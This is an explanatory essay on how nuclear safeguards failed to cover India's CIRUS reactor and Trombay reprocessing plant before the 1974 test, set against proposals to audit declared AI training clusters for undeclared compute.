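# Safeguards on declared facilities, India's 1974 plutonium, and audits of AI training clusters

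## Background: bomb plutonium, safeguards and AI training

Nuclear safeguards are checks in which an outside body verifies that nuclear material and equipment are not used for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, has sent inspectors to do this since 1962. Researchers have proposed comparable checks for the large clusters of computer chips on which companies train AI models. An operator would report a cluster, and an auditor would check that the work done there matched the report. Such an audit would cover only reported clusters, which raises the question of whether it could reveal a large training run elsewhere.

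India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 is an apparent precedent that is easy to misread. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Indian chemists extracted the plutonium from the reactor's used fuel at a plant in the same complex, at Trombay in Mumbai. India kept its preparations for the test secret, but the reactor and the plant were public knowledge. An image in CNDP (2022), a publication of an Indian disarmament coalition, shows that American satellites were photographing the site by 1966. Abraham and Ramana recall in an article for the test's fiftieth anniversary that Homi Bhabha, the head of the nuclear programme, declared in October 1964 that India could build a bomb within 18 months of deciding to.

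Outsiders had no right to inspect the CIRUS reactor or the reprocessing plant at Trombay, and no IAEA agreement covered either. India had promised Canada and the United States to use CIRUS peacefully, but the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, describes the Canadian agreement as containing only "minimal safeguards". The IAEA's standard rules did not extend to reprocessing plants until 1966, when the Indian one was already running. The inspectors of 1974 did not overlook anything, because they had not been given anything at Trombay to inspect.

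### From uranium fuel to bomb plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, two forms (isotopes) of the element that differ in the number of neutrons in the nucleus. The rarer isotope keeps a reactor going. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, releases energy and throws off more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. Other neutrons run into uranium-238, which absorbs them. The resulting nucleus emits two beta particles (fast electrons), one after the other, and in doing so becomes plutonium-239:

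uranium-238 + neutron → uranium-239 → neptunium-239 → plutonium-239

Almost every working reactor makes plutonium, whatever its purpose. Heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A reactor that uses it, such as CIRUS, can run on natural uranium, so its owner does not need an enrichment plant to raise the share of uranium-235.

The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which can split spontaneously. The US National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* explains that a bomb squeezes plutonium with chemical explosives and starts the chain reaction at the best moment. A stray neutron from plutonium-240 can start it too early, and the device may then blow itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted. Weapons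 producers therefore remove the fuel at low burn-up, meaning after drawing little energy from it. La Radioactivité, a French educational site, gives four months as the longest stay for fuel in a reactor built for this purpose. The plutonium is typically about 93 percent plutonium-239.

Power companies leave their fuel in much longer because such brief irradiation would be wasteful. A research reactor usually makes no use of its heat, so frequent fuel changes cost its owner less and look less odd from outside. Short irradiation makes the bomb-maker's job easier, but it isn't required. The National Academy of Sciences cites calculations that even a fairly simple bomb made from power-reactor plutonium would explode with the force of one or a few thousand tons of TNT if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment.

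The plutonium can't be used in a bomb while it is still in the fuel, where it is a small part of a mass of uranium and intensely radioactive fission products, the fragments of split nuclei. Reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically from the rest. Workers dissolve the used fuel behind heavy shielding and extract the plutonium, which behaves differently in solution from uranium because it is a different element. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates how long a country with tested and working plants would need to turn various materials into finished bomb components: one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal.

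Making a plutonium bomb requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so it has to be produced in reactor fuel and then separated from that fuel by reprocessing. This gives an outside body two places to check. India had both facilities in one complex, and the IAEA had access to neither.

### What a safeguards inspector does

Most of the work is bookkeeping. In the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities*, a short public guide, the agency compares material accountancy to the audit of a bank. Inspectors set a plant's own records beside the reports that the government has sent to Vienna, and then check that the material is physically there. Over each accounting period they look at a simple balance:

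material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, takes in 30 kg and ships out 25 kg. Its books then show 55 kg. If the operator measures 54.4 kg at the end of the year, 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. Whether that matters depends on how precise the measurements are. Measurement error could easily account for the gap if the standard error is 0.5 kg, but if it is 0.1 kg, the gap needs another explanation.

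The method works best where the material comes in pieces that an inspector can count, such as the numbered fuel assemblies in a reactor. A reprocessing plant is among the hardest plants to keep accounts for, and it is also the one that brings a country closest to a bomb. It handles liquids and powders, some of which cling to pipes and filters, so every balance there has a significant measurement error.

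Inspectors cannot be everywhere all year, so they rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal is a tamper-evident fastening on a container or door. Some seals contain a fibre-optic loop and electronics that log every opening. Inspectors also weigh material, take readings with radiation detectors, send small samples to laboratories and wipe surfaces for traces of unreported material. They check storage ponds for the blue glow that used fuel gives off in water, since a dummy assembly does not glow. They also compare the building with its submitted plans, because an operator could put extra uranium into an inspected reactor and later remove it with the unreported plutonium it now contains.

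The IAEA plans safeguards around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The agency defines this as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. Advanced weapons programmes can make a bomb with as little as 3.5 kg, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* puts the plutonium output of CIRUS at about 4 to 7 kg a year, so the reactor took between one and two years to make a significant quantity. Inspectors had no such numerical goals in 1974. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center traces them to proposals that an advisory group sent to the IAEA in 1977.

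### Correctness and completeness

When a landlord lists three flats on a tax return, a tax inspector can check the return for correctness by comparing the stated rents with leases and bank statements, and may end up certain that every figure is right. The return is complete only if the landlord has no fourth flat, and the papers for the first three may contain no trace of one. To find out, the inspector needs other evidence, such as the land register or a neighbour's account.

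For its first decades the IAEA was much better at checking that a country's report was correct than that it was complete. Richard Hooper, a former official who had managed its reform programme of the 1990s, wrote for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors used to verify a country's initial report and then check declared locations one by one, on the "tacit assumption" that the report was complete. The agency began to test that assumption routinely only from 1991, which meant looking at the country as a whole, through its imports, its research, satellite pictures and the consistency of its entire programme. Completeness is still harder to establish. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that for 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had accepted both full safeguards and the wider access rights of the 1990s. For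 61 of the 137, it could draw that conclusion only about the declared material.

Asking whether a declaration is complete also assumes that the country must declare everything, which not every agreement requires. Comprehensive safeguards, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires of its members without nuclear weapons, apply to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Item-specific safeguards apply only to named reactors, fuel or equipment, usually imported ones. Under an item-specific agreement, the IAEA looks for diversion of the listed material and misuse of the listed items, but does not search the rest of the country.

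### Undeclared, unsafeguarded and secret

Because these duties differ, "undeclared" has a narrow meaning. A facility is undeclared if its government had a duty to report it to the IAEA and did not. A government without that duty commits no breach by leaving a facility unreported, however dangerous the facility may be. An unsafeguarded facility is one that no inspection agreement covers. Its owner may have broken no rule, and may show it to journalists. A facility is secret if outsiders don't know about it, regardless of its owner's legal duties or inspectors' rights.

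The terms can overlap. An undeclared plant usually starts out secret, but a foreign intelligence service may discover it years before its government admits to it. During those years, the plant is undeclared but not secret. A country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty can build a plant that is both secret and unsafeguarded without having to report it to the IAEA. India's reprocessing plant at Trombay was unsafeguarded but not secret. It was not undeclared either, because India had not joined the treaty and had no general duty to declare its facilities.

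Confusing the terms leads to the wrong remedy. Better detection helps against hidden plants, but it would have done little about Trombay, where the problem was what the agreements covered.

### Training runs and computing power

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer makes predictions on a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have probably used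 more.

Much of this arithmetic can proceed in parallel, and AI chips are processors that specialise in doing many operations at once. A cluster is a group of such chips with network links that let them work on the same model. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, counts one H100 as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, in a low-precision format that uses 8 bits per number. The size of a run then follows from a multiplication:

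total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about three months on a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents operating at a third of its top speed. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about two years and five months. Both times roughly double in a 16-bit format, which these chips process more slowly. An operator can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point, since a model that takes years to train is likely to be out of date when it is finished.

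Epoch AI's figures for the world's largest AI data center rise from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months. A data center with 760,000 H100-equivalents would take about twelve days to do the Grok 4 computation, on the same assumptions.

This scale makes computing power attractive for governments to regulate, because tens of thousands of chips have to be bought, housed, powered and cooled, while code and data are easy to copy and hide. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) confine their proposals to the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, arguing that rules at this level can reach the most advanced models and leave smaller projects alone. They also expect that rival states will be reluctant to restrain themselves unless each can check on the others. The number of operations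 is only a proxy for danger, and they acknowledge that someone must separately work out whether a given limit addresses the underlying risk.

AI chips are more like the reactor than the plutonium, because their owner can use them for permitted or forbidden work. Computing leaves no material that an inspector could weigh a year later, and anyone who has the finished model's file can copy it. An auditor would have to account for how the chips were used over time, with methods quite different from the weighing and sealing of nuclear material.

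The distinction between correctness and completeness carries over better to AI training. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared computing follows the rules from establishing that there is no large-scale undeclared computing. The second task has two parts, because an operator could run unreported work in a known data center, or could use a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

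An AI counterpart of Trombay would be a different problem: a data center whose location is public but whose owner has never agreed to an audit. Epoch AI named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026 and publishes capacity estimates for dozens of others by name, but auditors don't gain a right to enter a data center because it is listed.

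## What the supply agreements let inspectors check in India

India acquired its first large reactors in separate deals, each with its own inspection rules. For CIRUS, the earliest, the suppliers asked for little more than promises. When India bought power reactors in the 1960s, the sellers insisted on the right to inspect them.

### The reactor and its heavy water

Canada and India signed the CIRUS agreement on 28 April 1956. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the text, says Canada gave India a reactor modelled on its own research reactor, NRX. The reactor was aid under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development programme. India provided the site, labour and local materials. Either country could supply the fuel, on terms the two governments left to be settled later.

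India promised to use the reactor "and any products resulting from its use" only for peaceful purposes (quoted in Abraham and Ramana). Plutonium is one of those products, so the promise covered all the plutonium made in the reactor, whichever country supplied the uranium. But the agreement gave Canada no right to enter the building, count the fuel or see the records.

The heavy water came from the United States. In January 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency in charge of both bomb production and nuclear exports, approved the sale of 11 short tons to India, in addition to an earlier 10 (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). The commission judged the sale to be in the interest of national security and charged $28 a pound, or $616,000 for the 11 tons. India had to use the water in its research reactor programme and keep it within its own jurisdiction. The commission's minutes list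 no right of inspection among the conditions.

The contract, as quoted by the State Department (1970), let India use the heavy water only for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". (American papers date the contract to both 16 March 1956 and 16 March 1960. The January approval fits 1956 better.) This wording is narrower than Canada's because it covers the water but not what the reactor makes. None of the heavy water ends up in the plutonium, so Washington had to argue that plutonium made using the water carried the same condition. The legal annex to Sisco's (1972) State Department briefing, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*, took this view and extended it to "subsequent generations", meaning plutonium later bred from the first.

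### The Canadian letter of February 1960

The two governments settled the fuel question in a letter that Canada's High Commissioner in New Delhi sent to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru on 6 February 1960. Both wanted to keep it quiet. Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy in Washington let an American official read the letter but not keep a copy. The official summarised its six paragraphs in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) of 26 April:

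1. Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements.
2. The use of Indian fuel elements in the reactor would receive special consideration.
3. The Canadian material, and any plutonium made by using it, would serve only peaceful purposes.
4. India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and inspect itself, with a physical audit of the fuel elements once a year.
5. If Canada asked, India would agree to a joint audit, and the two countries would write the report together.
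6. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian elements. India had the option of putting an equivalent amount of plutonium at Canada's disposal at a fair market price, and Canada had the first option to buy, for peaceful uses, whatever plutonium India did not want to keep.

The sixth paragraph also included an admission that the rule was unworkable, because Canadian and Indian fuel elements would be in the reactor together and nobody could tell which plutonium came from which country's fuel.

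Natural uranium has the same mix of isotopes wherever it is mined, and the make-up of the plutonium depends on how long and how intensely neutrons have struck the fuel, so the plutonium's isotopes don't show which country supplied the uranium. A neutron from a Canadian fuel element may also make plutonium in the Indian element beside it, and it isn't clear whose plutonium that is. While the elements are whole, an inspector can tell them apart by serial number and calculate roughly how much plutonium each one holds. Once workers have dissolved them in the same tank, the distinction exists only in the records India kept.

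The equivalent-amount option avoided this through bookkeeping. For example, if the reactor made 6 kg of plutonium in a year and half of its fuel was Canadian, India could count any 3 kg as the Canadian share. Canada could then request an audit of only that share, although the 1956 promise still covered all 6 kg.

The American official told Williamson that the letter meant "the Canadians had no safeguards". Williamson, speaking off the record, said he completely disagreed with the terms. Lorne Gray, the president of Canada's state nuclear company, had negotiated them with Homi Bhabha before the Canadian foreign ministry knew about the talks. The ministry could then do little more than insist on a formal exchange between governments.

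Williamson called again three days later to argue that Canada could not put safeguards into a supplement to the 1956 agreement because the agreement itself contained none. The American replied that Washington made a practice of adding missing safeguards whenever it amended an agreement or sold fuel under one. The American seems to have been right about the law. Canada's real difficulty was that it had little bargaining power left. Williamson explained that if Canada had refused, India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their reputation.

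### The IAEA's first rules

The IAEA had no authority to inspect CIRUS. Its 1956 Statute lets inspectors examine designs, demand records and reports, and have access at all times to places and people. These powers apply only to projects that the agency has assisted or where the governments concerned ask for safeguards. CIRUS was not an IAEA project, and neither India nor Canada asked for safeguards.

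The agency also had no standard procedures until 1961, a year after CIRUS started. The first set, INFCIRC/26, applied to reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. CIRUS, at 40 megawatts, would have qualified. The IAEA's board added larger reactors in 1964 and replaced the whole text in 1965 with INFCIRC/66. Revisions added reprocessing plants in 1966 and, in 1968, plants that convert nuclear material or make fuel. The procedures bound a country only if its government signed an agreement applying them to particular items.

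### Tarapur and Rajasthan

India did sign such agreements for its power stations. On 8 August 1963 it signed one with the United States for two reactors at Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai. The United States promised to supply the enriched uranium the station needed for 25 years. In return, according to Sisco's legal annex, India guaranteed that the fuel and equipment would serve no "military purpose" and gave the United States rights of inspection and access. The guarantee also covered the plutonium the station produced and any later generations of plutonium made using it. The IAEA took over the inspection and access rights in January 1971.

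Canada supplied the first power reactor in Rajasthan under an agreement of December 1963, which the two governments amended three years later. According to a later safeguards agreement published by the IAEA, both sides promised to make only peaceful use of the fissionable material from the Indian station and Canada's own at Douglas Point. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963) records Paul Martin, Canada's foreign minister, telling his American counterpart that the IAEA thought the safeguards might fall below its standards. An agreement between Canada, India and the agency, which the Canada Treaty Series' *Atomic energy* (1974) lists under 1971, then brought in IAEA inspection.

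The United States let India use American heavy water in the Rajasthan reactor on condition that safeguards applied to the plutonium made while the water was there. It had sold India heavy water for CIRUS without inspection. The table shows how uneven the safeguards were by May 1974. Its start dates come from a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons programmes.

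| Facility | Supplier | Start | Who could inspect | What India had promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS research reactor | Canada; heavy water from the United States | 1960 | India itself; Canada jointly with India on request, for Canadian fuel only | Peaceful use of the reactor, its products and the heavy water |
| Trombay reprocessing plant | India; design role of the American firm Vitro disputed | 1964 | No outside body | Nothing about the plant; the promises on CIRUS plutonium still applied inside it |
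| Tarapur power station, two reactors | United States | 1969 | United States, then the IAEA from 1971 | Peaceful, non-military use of fuel, equipment and plutonium |
| Rajasthan power station, first reactor | Canada; some heavy water from the United States | 1973 | IAEA, under the agreement of 1971 | Peaceful use of the fissionable material produced |

### The plant that India built

Nehru approved the reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1958, and construction began in 1961. Planners chose a capacity of about 20 tonnes of fuel a year to match the output of CIRUS. The plant used Purex, a process the United States had developed for its weapons programme. In Purex, an oily solvent draws the uranium and plutonium out of the dissolved fuel, and a further chemical step separates the two.

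Accounts differ on how much of the plant was Indian work. Indian officials credit their own engineers, led by the chemical engineer Homi Sethna, while some histories say that Vitro designed it. Both may be partly right, since Vitro could have drawn up a design that Indian engineers then worked out in detail and built. Much of the chemistry was also public by then, because governments had released a good deal of it at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva, over which Bhabha presided. India said it wanted plutonium for a civilian purpose, as fuel for later reactors that would draw on the country's large thorium reserves.

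Whichever account is correct, the agreements of the time did not cover the Trombay plant itself. Suppliers attached conditions to things they shipped, such as a reactor, fuel or heavy water. No government had supplied the plant, so none had a contract in which to ask for access. The promises about CIRUS plutonium still applied to the material inside the plant, but without inspection. In an early safeguards paper that the National Security Archive has published, officials on the supplier side expected recipient countries to build "uncontrolled" reactors and other plants of their own. With uranium also on sale free of controls, such countries could run nuclear programmes outside all safeguards.

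### India's objections and the suppliers' rivalry

In a 1960 note to the American embassy, now held by the National Security Archive, India objected to the IAEA's planned system mainly because it was discriminatory. Controls would fall on the less industrialised countries, which were the ones asking for the agency's help, while developed countries would remain free of them. India also argued that nations recently freed from colonial rule were bound to fear that outside inspection of something as vital as power production would cost them their independence. It said it would favour a system that applied to every country.

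The note also argued on technical grounds that a reactor alone does not give a country a bomb, because the country also needs a continuous supply of nuclear material and considerable industrial skill. A country with that skill could build its own reactors, so safeguards on imported equipment would burden only the countries least able to make weapons. For uranium ore and concentrates, the note held that a simple promise of peaceful use should be enough, because they were easy to buy and some countries were supplying them to others for military use. As an interim measure, India would accept controls on "special" fissionable material, such as enriched uranium, above certain quantities.

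This position was self-interested but not foolish. India could mine uranium and build plants but could not enrich uranium, so it was offering to accept controls on the one thing it had to import. It later agreed to inspection at Tarapur, which ran on imported enriched uranium. The argument that skilled countries would build what they needed themselves describes the Trombay plant quite well. It is a weaker argument against safeguards on equipment, because CIRUS saved India years of work and produced the plutonium.

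Resentment over raw materials also played a part. The Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* reports that India saw American and British efforts to obtain its strategic minerals as "neo-colonial", particularly because neither would supply the technology to process them.

The suppliers could not agree on a common policy. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) of 12 July, the British diplomat Viscount Hood reports that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had appealed to Nehru in person to accept safeguards, without success. The Soviet Union had said publicly that it would require none on a power reactor for India, and France would not commit itself. British manufacturers were short of orders at home and wanted the business. Hood asked whether the risks of insisting on safeguards outweighed the advantages of keeping the Soviets out of the Indian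 economy. He mentioned possible compromises, including a reciprocal scheme with inspection on the British side too, but doubted that India would accept it.

Britain insisted on inspection when India invited bids for a 300-megawatt station. According to a British file summarised in *Pages 76-77 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), the French answered that they could not reasonably take on the obligations of the nuclear club without its privileges, so any supplier that demanded inspection risked losing the contract to one that did not. Suppliers' positions later converged, and a cable held by the Ford Library shows that by 1976 even Soviet heavy water for a second reactor in Rajasthan came with a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

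### Whether an explosion could be peaceful

On the morning of the 1974 test, India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the senior American diplomat in New Delhi that it was a peaceful experiment. According to *Indian Nuclear Test*, a State Department cable sent that day, he said India wanted to keep up with the technology for uses such as mining and earth moving. If he was right, India had kept its promises about CIRUS.

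The United States had rejected this reading four years earlier. In the autumn of 1970, American officials worried that India might be preparing an explosion. The State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970) explains that they decided to put their view on record because India could otherwise act on its own interpretation and then blame the United States for having kept silent. On 16 November they gave India's Atomic Energy Commission an aide-mémoire, a written diplomatic note, stating that the technology of peaceful nuclear explosives was "indistinguishable from that of nuclear weapons". The United States would therefore not accept that using CIRUS plutonium in an explosive was peaceful, whatever the explosive was for. According to the National Security Archive's summary, India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes".

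India had some support for its reading. The 1956 agreements did not define "peaceful", and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to run programmes that used nuclear explosions for engineering. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, recounts that India had already defended the right to peaceful explosions before the test, in the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two months after the explosion, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty on underground tests that left peaceful explosions to a separate agreement, and Indian newspapers took this as support. The United States answered, in the State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, that a country without nuclear weapons cannot develop a peaceful explosive without also acquiring a weapon capability.

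The Americans were right about the technology. Raja Ramanna, who led the design of the device, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. Their legal position was less secure, because the aide-mémoire was one party's interpretation, written 14 years after the original deal, and relied on a treaty that India had refused to join. A sentence in the 1956 texts excluding all nuclear explosives would have avoided the dispute.

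Washington also had few ways to enforce its reading. According to Sisco's annex, the only step in the atomic field likely to have much effect was withholding enriched uranium from Tarapur, a station unconnected with the plutonium. India might then refuse to pay some $88 million that it owed for the station and its first fuel. If the plutonium had not come from a reactor built or run with American help, the United States would have no legal ground to stop its deliveries.

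After the test, it was unclear whether India had used American heavy water to make the plutonium for the device. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) argued for asking India. India had been producing its own heavy water since 1962, and Americans had no right to check which water was in the CIRUS reactor. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Carter years shows an American ambassador still seeking adequate safeguards on the water in CIRUS.

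### If CIRUS had been under IAEA safeguards

If India and Canada had placed CIRUS under INFCIRC/66 in the mid-1960s, the rules would have applied to all nuclear material produced in the reactor, regardless of where the fuel came from. Inspectors would not have had to tell Canadian plutonium from Indian plutonium. Exemptions were available for reactors that produced no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year or had a capacity of less than 3 megawatts, but CIRUS was far above both limits.

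IAEA inspectors would have had the legal right to follow CIRUS plutonium into the Trombay plant when India sent the used fuel there for reprocessing. The 1966 revision provided for plants that came under inspection only because they held safeguarded material. If the IAEA agreed, India could have released the plutonium from safeguards by placing an equal amount of other plutonium under them, but it had no comparable stock to offer. Its only other sources of any size, Tarapur and Rajasthan, were already under inspection.

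It is less certain that inspectors would have caught a diversion at the plant. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reported in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that enough material for a first device could easily disappear under the heading of scrap or processing losses. No outsider was checking the plant's accounts in 1972, and inspectors would have made such a diversion harder to hide. By most accounts the device contained about 6 kg of plutonium, roughly a year's output from CIRUS, and nobody could have passed off a loss of that size in one year as measurement error. A slower diversion might have worked. If the plant handled 6 kg a year with a standard error of 5 percent, or 0.3 kg, an operator who took 0.7 kg a year for nine years would have left a gap of little more than two standard errors each year, enough to raise suspicion but not to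 prove a diversion.

Safeguards would not have settled the meaning of "peaceful" either. IAEA agreements of this kind ruled out military purposes, and the United States was still trying to persuade other members that this excluded every explosive. India questioned that view, according to the State Department's 1972 *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*. India could have said it was withdrawing plutonium for an engineering experiment, but it would have had to tell the inspectors about the withdrawal, and the suppliers would have learned of the plan before the explosion.

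India would probably have refused inspections, which is the weakest point in the counterfactual. In 1960 the Canadians believed that India would finish the reactor alone rather than accept them. In 1956 American officials asked only for a promise of peaceful use, though they may have had a better chance of getting inspections than Canada did. A reactor of this type cannot run without heavy water, few countries sold it, and India's own plant was six years away.

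## What was known about India's plutonium before the 1974 test

Canadian specialists occasionally visited CIRUS, but no outsider kept accounts of the plutonium at Trombay, so foreign governments had to judge India's stock and plans from scattered clues. They knew years before 1974 that India could build a bomb, and they knew roughly how much plutonium it might have. But they missed Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's decision in September 1972 to build a nuclear device and the preparations for testing it. Their files show roughly how much outsiders can learn about a plant they can locate but have no right to enter.

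### How much plutonium CIRUS made

India keeps its plutonium production secret, but the power of the reactor is public, and physicists can calculate from that. Splitting nuclei releases heat and neutrons in roughly fixed proportions, so the heat output indicates how many neutrons were available to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, puts the yield at about 0.9 grams per megawatt-day (the heat that one megawatt delivers in a day), if the operator removes the fuel at a burn-up of about 1,000 megawatt-days per ton. CIRUS had a heat output of 40 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would have made:

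40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.9 grams per megawatt-day ≈ 13.1 kg of plutonium

No reactor runs at full output all year, because its operators have to stop it for repairs and fuel changes. At 50 to 80 percent of full output, CIRUS would have made 6.6 to 10.5 kg of plutonium a year, the range that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn gives. Rajaraman assumes 70 percent, or 9.2 kg. NTI's lower estimate of 4 to 7 kg implies that the reactor ran at only about 30 to 53 percent.

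These differences add up over a decade. CIRUS had its first chain reaction on 10 July 1960, according to the Deccan Herald, but Rajaraman treats it as operational only from 1963. The totals below start from January 1963.

| Share of full output | Plutonium per year | Total by the end of 1969 | Total by the test in May 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 kg | 28 kg | 45 kg |
| 50% | 6.6 kg | 46 kg | 75 kg |
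| 70% | 9.2 kg | 64 kg | 105 kg |
| 80% | 10.5 kg | 74 kg | 120 kg |

All of this is plutonium inside used fuel. India's separated stock seems to have been far smaller.

### From the reprocessing plant to the bomb

The Trombay plant had more capacity on paper than CIRUS required. Rajaraman puts its capacity at 30 tons of fuel a year from 1964, 50 percent more than the 20 tonnes its planners had chosen. At a burn-up of 1,000 megawatt-days per ton and 70 percent of full output, CIRUS would have discharged only about 10 tons a year. But the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Smiling Buddha*, an online history that draws on books by George Perkovich and Raj Chengappa, reports that the plant developed a serious leak in 1970 and had to shut down. Its engineers first hoped to restart it within a year. By late 1972 they knew they would need at least another year.

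Most of the plutonium that the plant had separated by then went into a small test reactor called PURNIMA. The physicist P.K. Iyengar had toured the Soviet research centre at Dubna in the winter of 1968–69 and seen a plutonium-fuelled reactor with nothing in it to slow the neutrons. Such a reactor can produce very short bursts of fission and behaves rather like the core of a bomb, so it is useful for checking a bomb designer's calculations. Iyengar wanted one for India, and the leaders of the nuclear programme approved it in January 1969. They had to wait until 1970 for enough plutonium to start building.

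According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's First Bomb*, PURNIMA had 177 steel rods holding 18 kg of plutonium as 21.6 kg of oxide. That much oxide would contain about 19 kg of plutonium, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The reactor started up on 18 May 1972, two years to the day before the test.

PURNIMA ran at a nominal one watt. Splitting a gram of plutonium releases about one megawatt-day of heat, so eight months at that power would have used less than a milligram, and almost all of the reactor's plutonium remained available. In January 1973 Raja Ramanna, the head of the Trombay centre, shut the reactor down to get plutonium for the device, because the reprocessing plant was still out of action and little other plutonium was left. The device's core took about 6 kg. The Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that India's entire separated stock in 1974 was enough for three bombs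 at most.

Several ordinary explanations could account for a stock of about 20 kg, which looks small compared with the figures in the table. Used fuel has to cool before workers can dissolve it, and Rajaraman allows three years. On that schedule, a plant that stopped in 1970 would have handled only the fuel discharged by about the end of 1966. CIRUS would have made 20 kg in the four years from 1963 if it had averaged 38 percent of full output, which is plausible for a new reactor. CIRUS may equally have averaged more than that while the plant ran poorly, in which case tens of kilograms of plutonium were still in stored fuel when India tested its device.

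Canadian specialists' best estimate was much higher, at 50 to 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium from CIRUS alone, according to a cable the US embassy in Ottawa sent on 3 June, two weeks after the test (US State Department, 1974). The official who made the estimate privately thought the true amount was near the top of that range or well above it, although the embassy called the number closer to a guess. The estimate matches the table quite well if the Canadians were counting all the plutonium the reactor had made, but it is hard to reconcile with Ramanna's need to dismantle a reactor for 6 kg if they meant only plutonium ready for use in bombs.

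### Signs at Trombay from 1964 to 1970

India's Department of Atomic Energy announced the start-up of its reprocessing plant in an April 1964 press release, which also covered the plant's purpose and safety. The American consulate in Bombay forwarded a copy to Washington without classifying it. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) includes the document.

American intelligence got its first strong clue to India's thinking when it learned that operators were changing the fuel core of the CIRUS reactor every six months. In *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, a memorandum to the Secretary of State dated 14 May, Hughes (1964) judged this interval much too short for normal research but ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium. Hughes concluded that India had made its first deliberate choice on the way to a bomb by deciding to have unsafeguarded weapons-grade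 plutonium available on demand, or at least the capacity to make it.

The inference was a good one. India said publicly that it wanted plutonium to fuel later power reactors, which can use plutonium from fuel with a much higher burn-up. The frequent fuel changes were therefore stronger evidence than the plant that India might want a bomb, but they showed only that it was keeping that option open. The State Department's analysts wrote in the memorandum, as quoted by The Hindu, that they had no evidence of a weapons research programme and would expect to see some if one existed.

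At least one senior Indian, the diplomat R.K. Nehru, was fairly open about the military option. Some time after Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru died in May 1964, R.K. Nehru told an Australian colleague that the plutonium process had some industrial uses but mattered mainly because it would be available for military manufacture if needed. *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* also records R.K. Nehru's assurance that the late prime minister had known this when he authorised the project.

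American analysts followed the programme closely for the next two years. In November 1964 the CIA reported that India was building a plant to make plutonium metal, the form a bomb needs, and planned to start running it in 1966. An interagency estimate of October 1965 noted that India might present any underground test as peaceful, as it did in 1974. In March 1966 the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi to report any activity in remote areas that might indicate a test site. A month later the CIA had reports that Indian scientists were doing limited research to shorten the time needed to produce a weapon once India decided to build one.

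An American KH-7 satellite photographed Trombay on 19 February 1966, and the US government released the picture in 2002. Anyone who knows the site can pick out the reactor's dome near the water. But Ramana (2022), in *The Inaccessible Archive*, points out that an analyst can learn little from such pictures about how efficiently the reactor ran. The rows of the table differ in the efficiency they assume.

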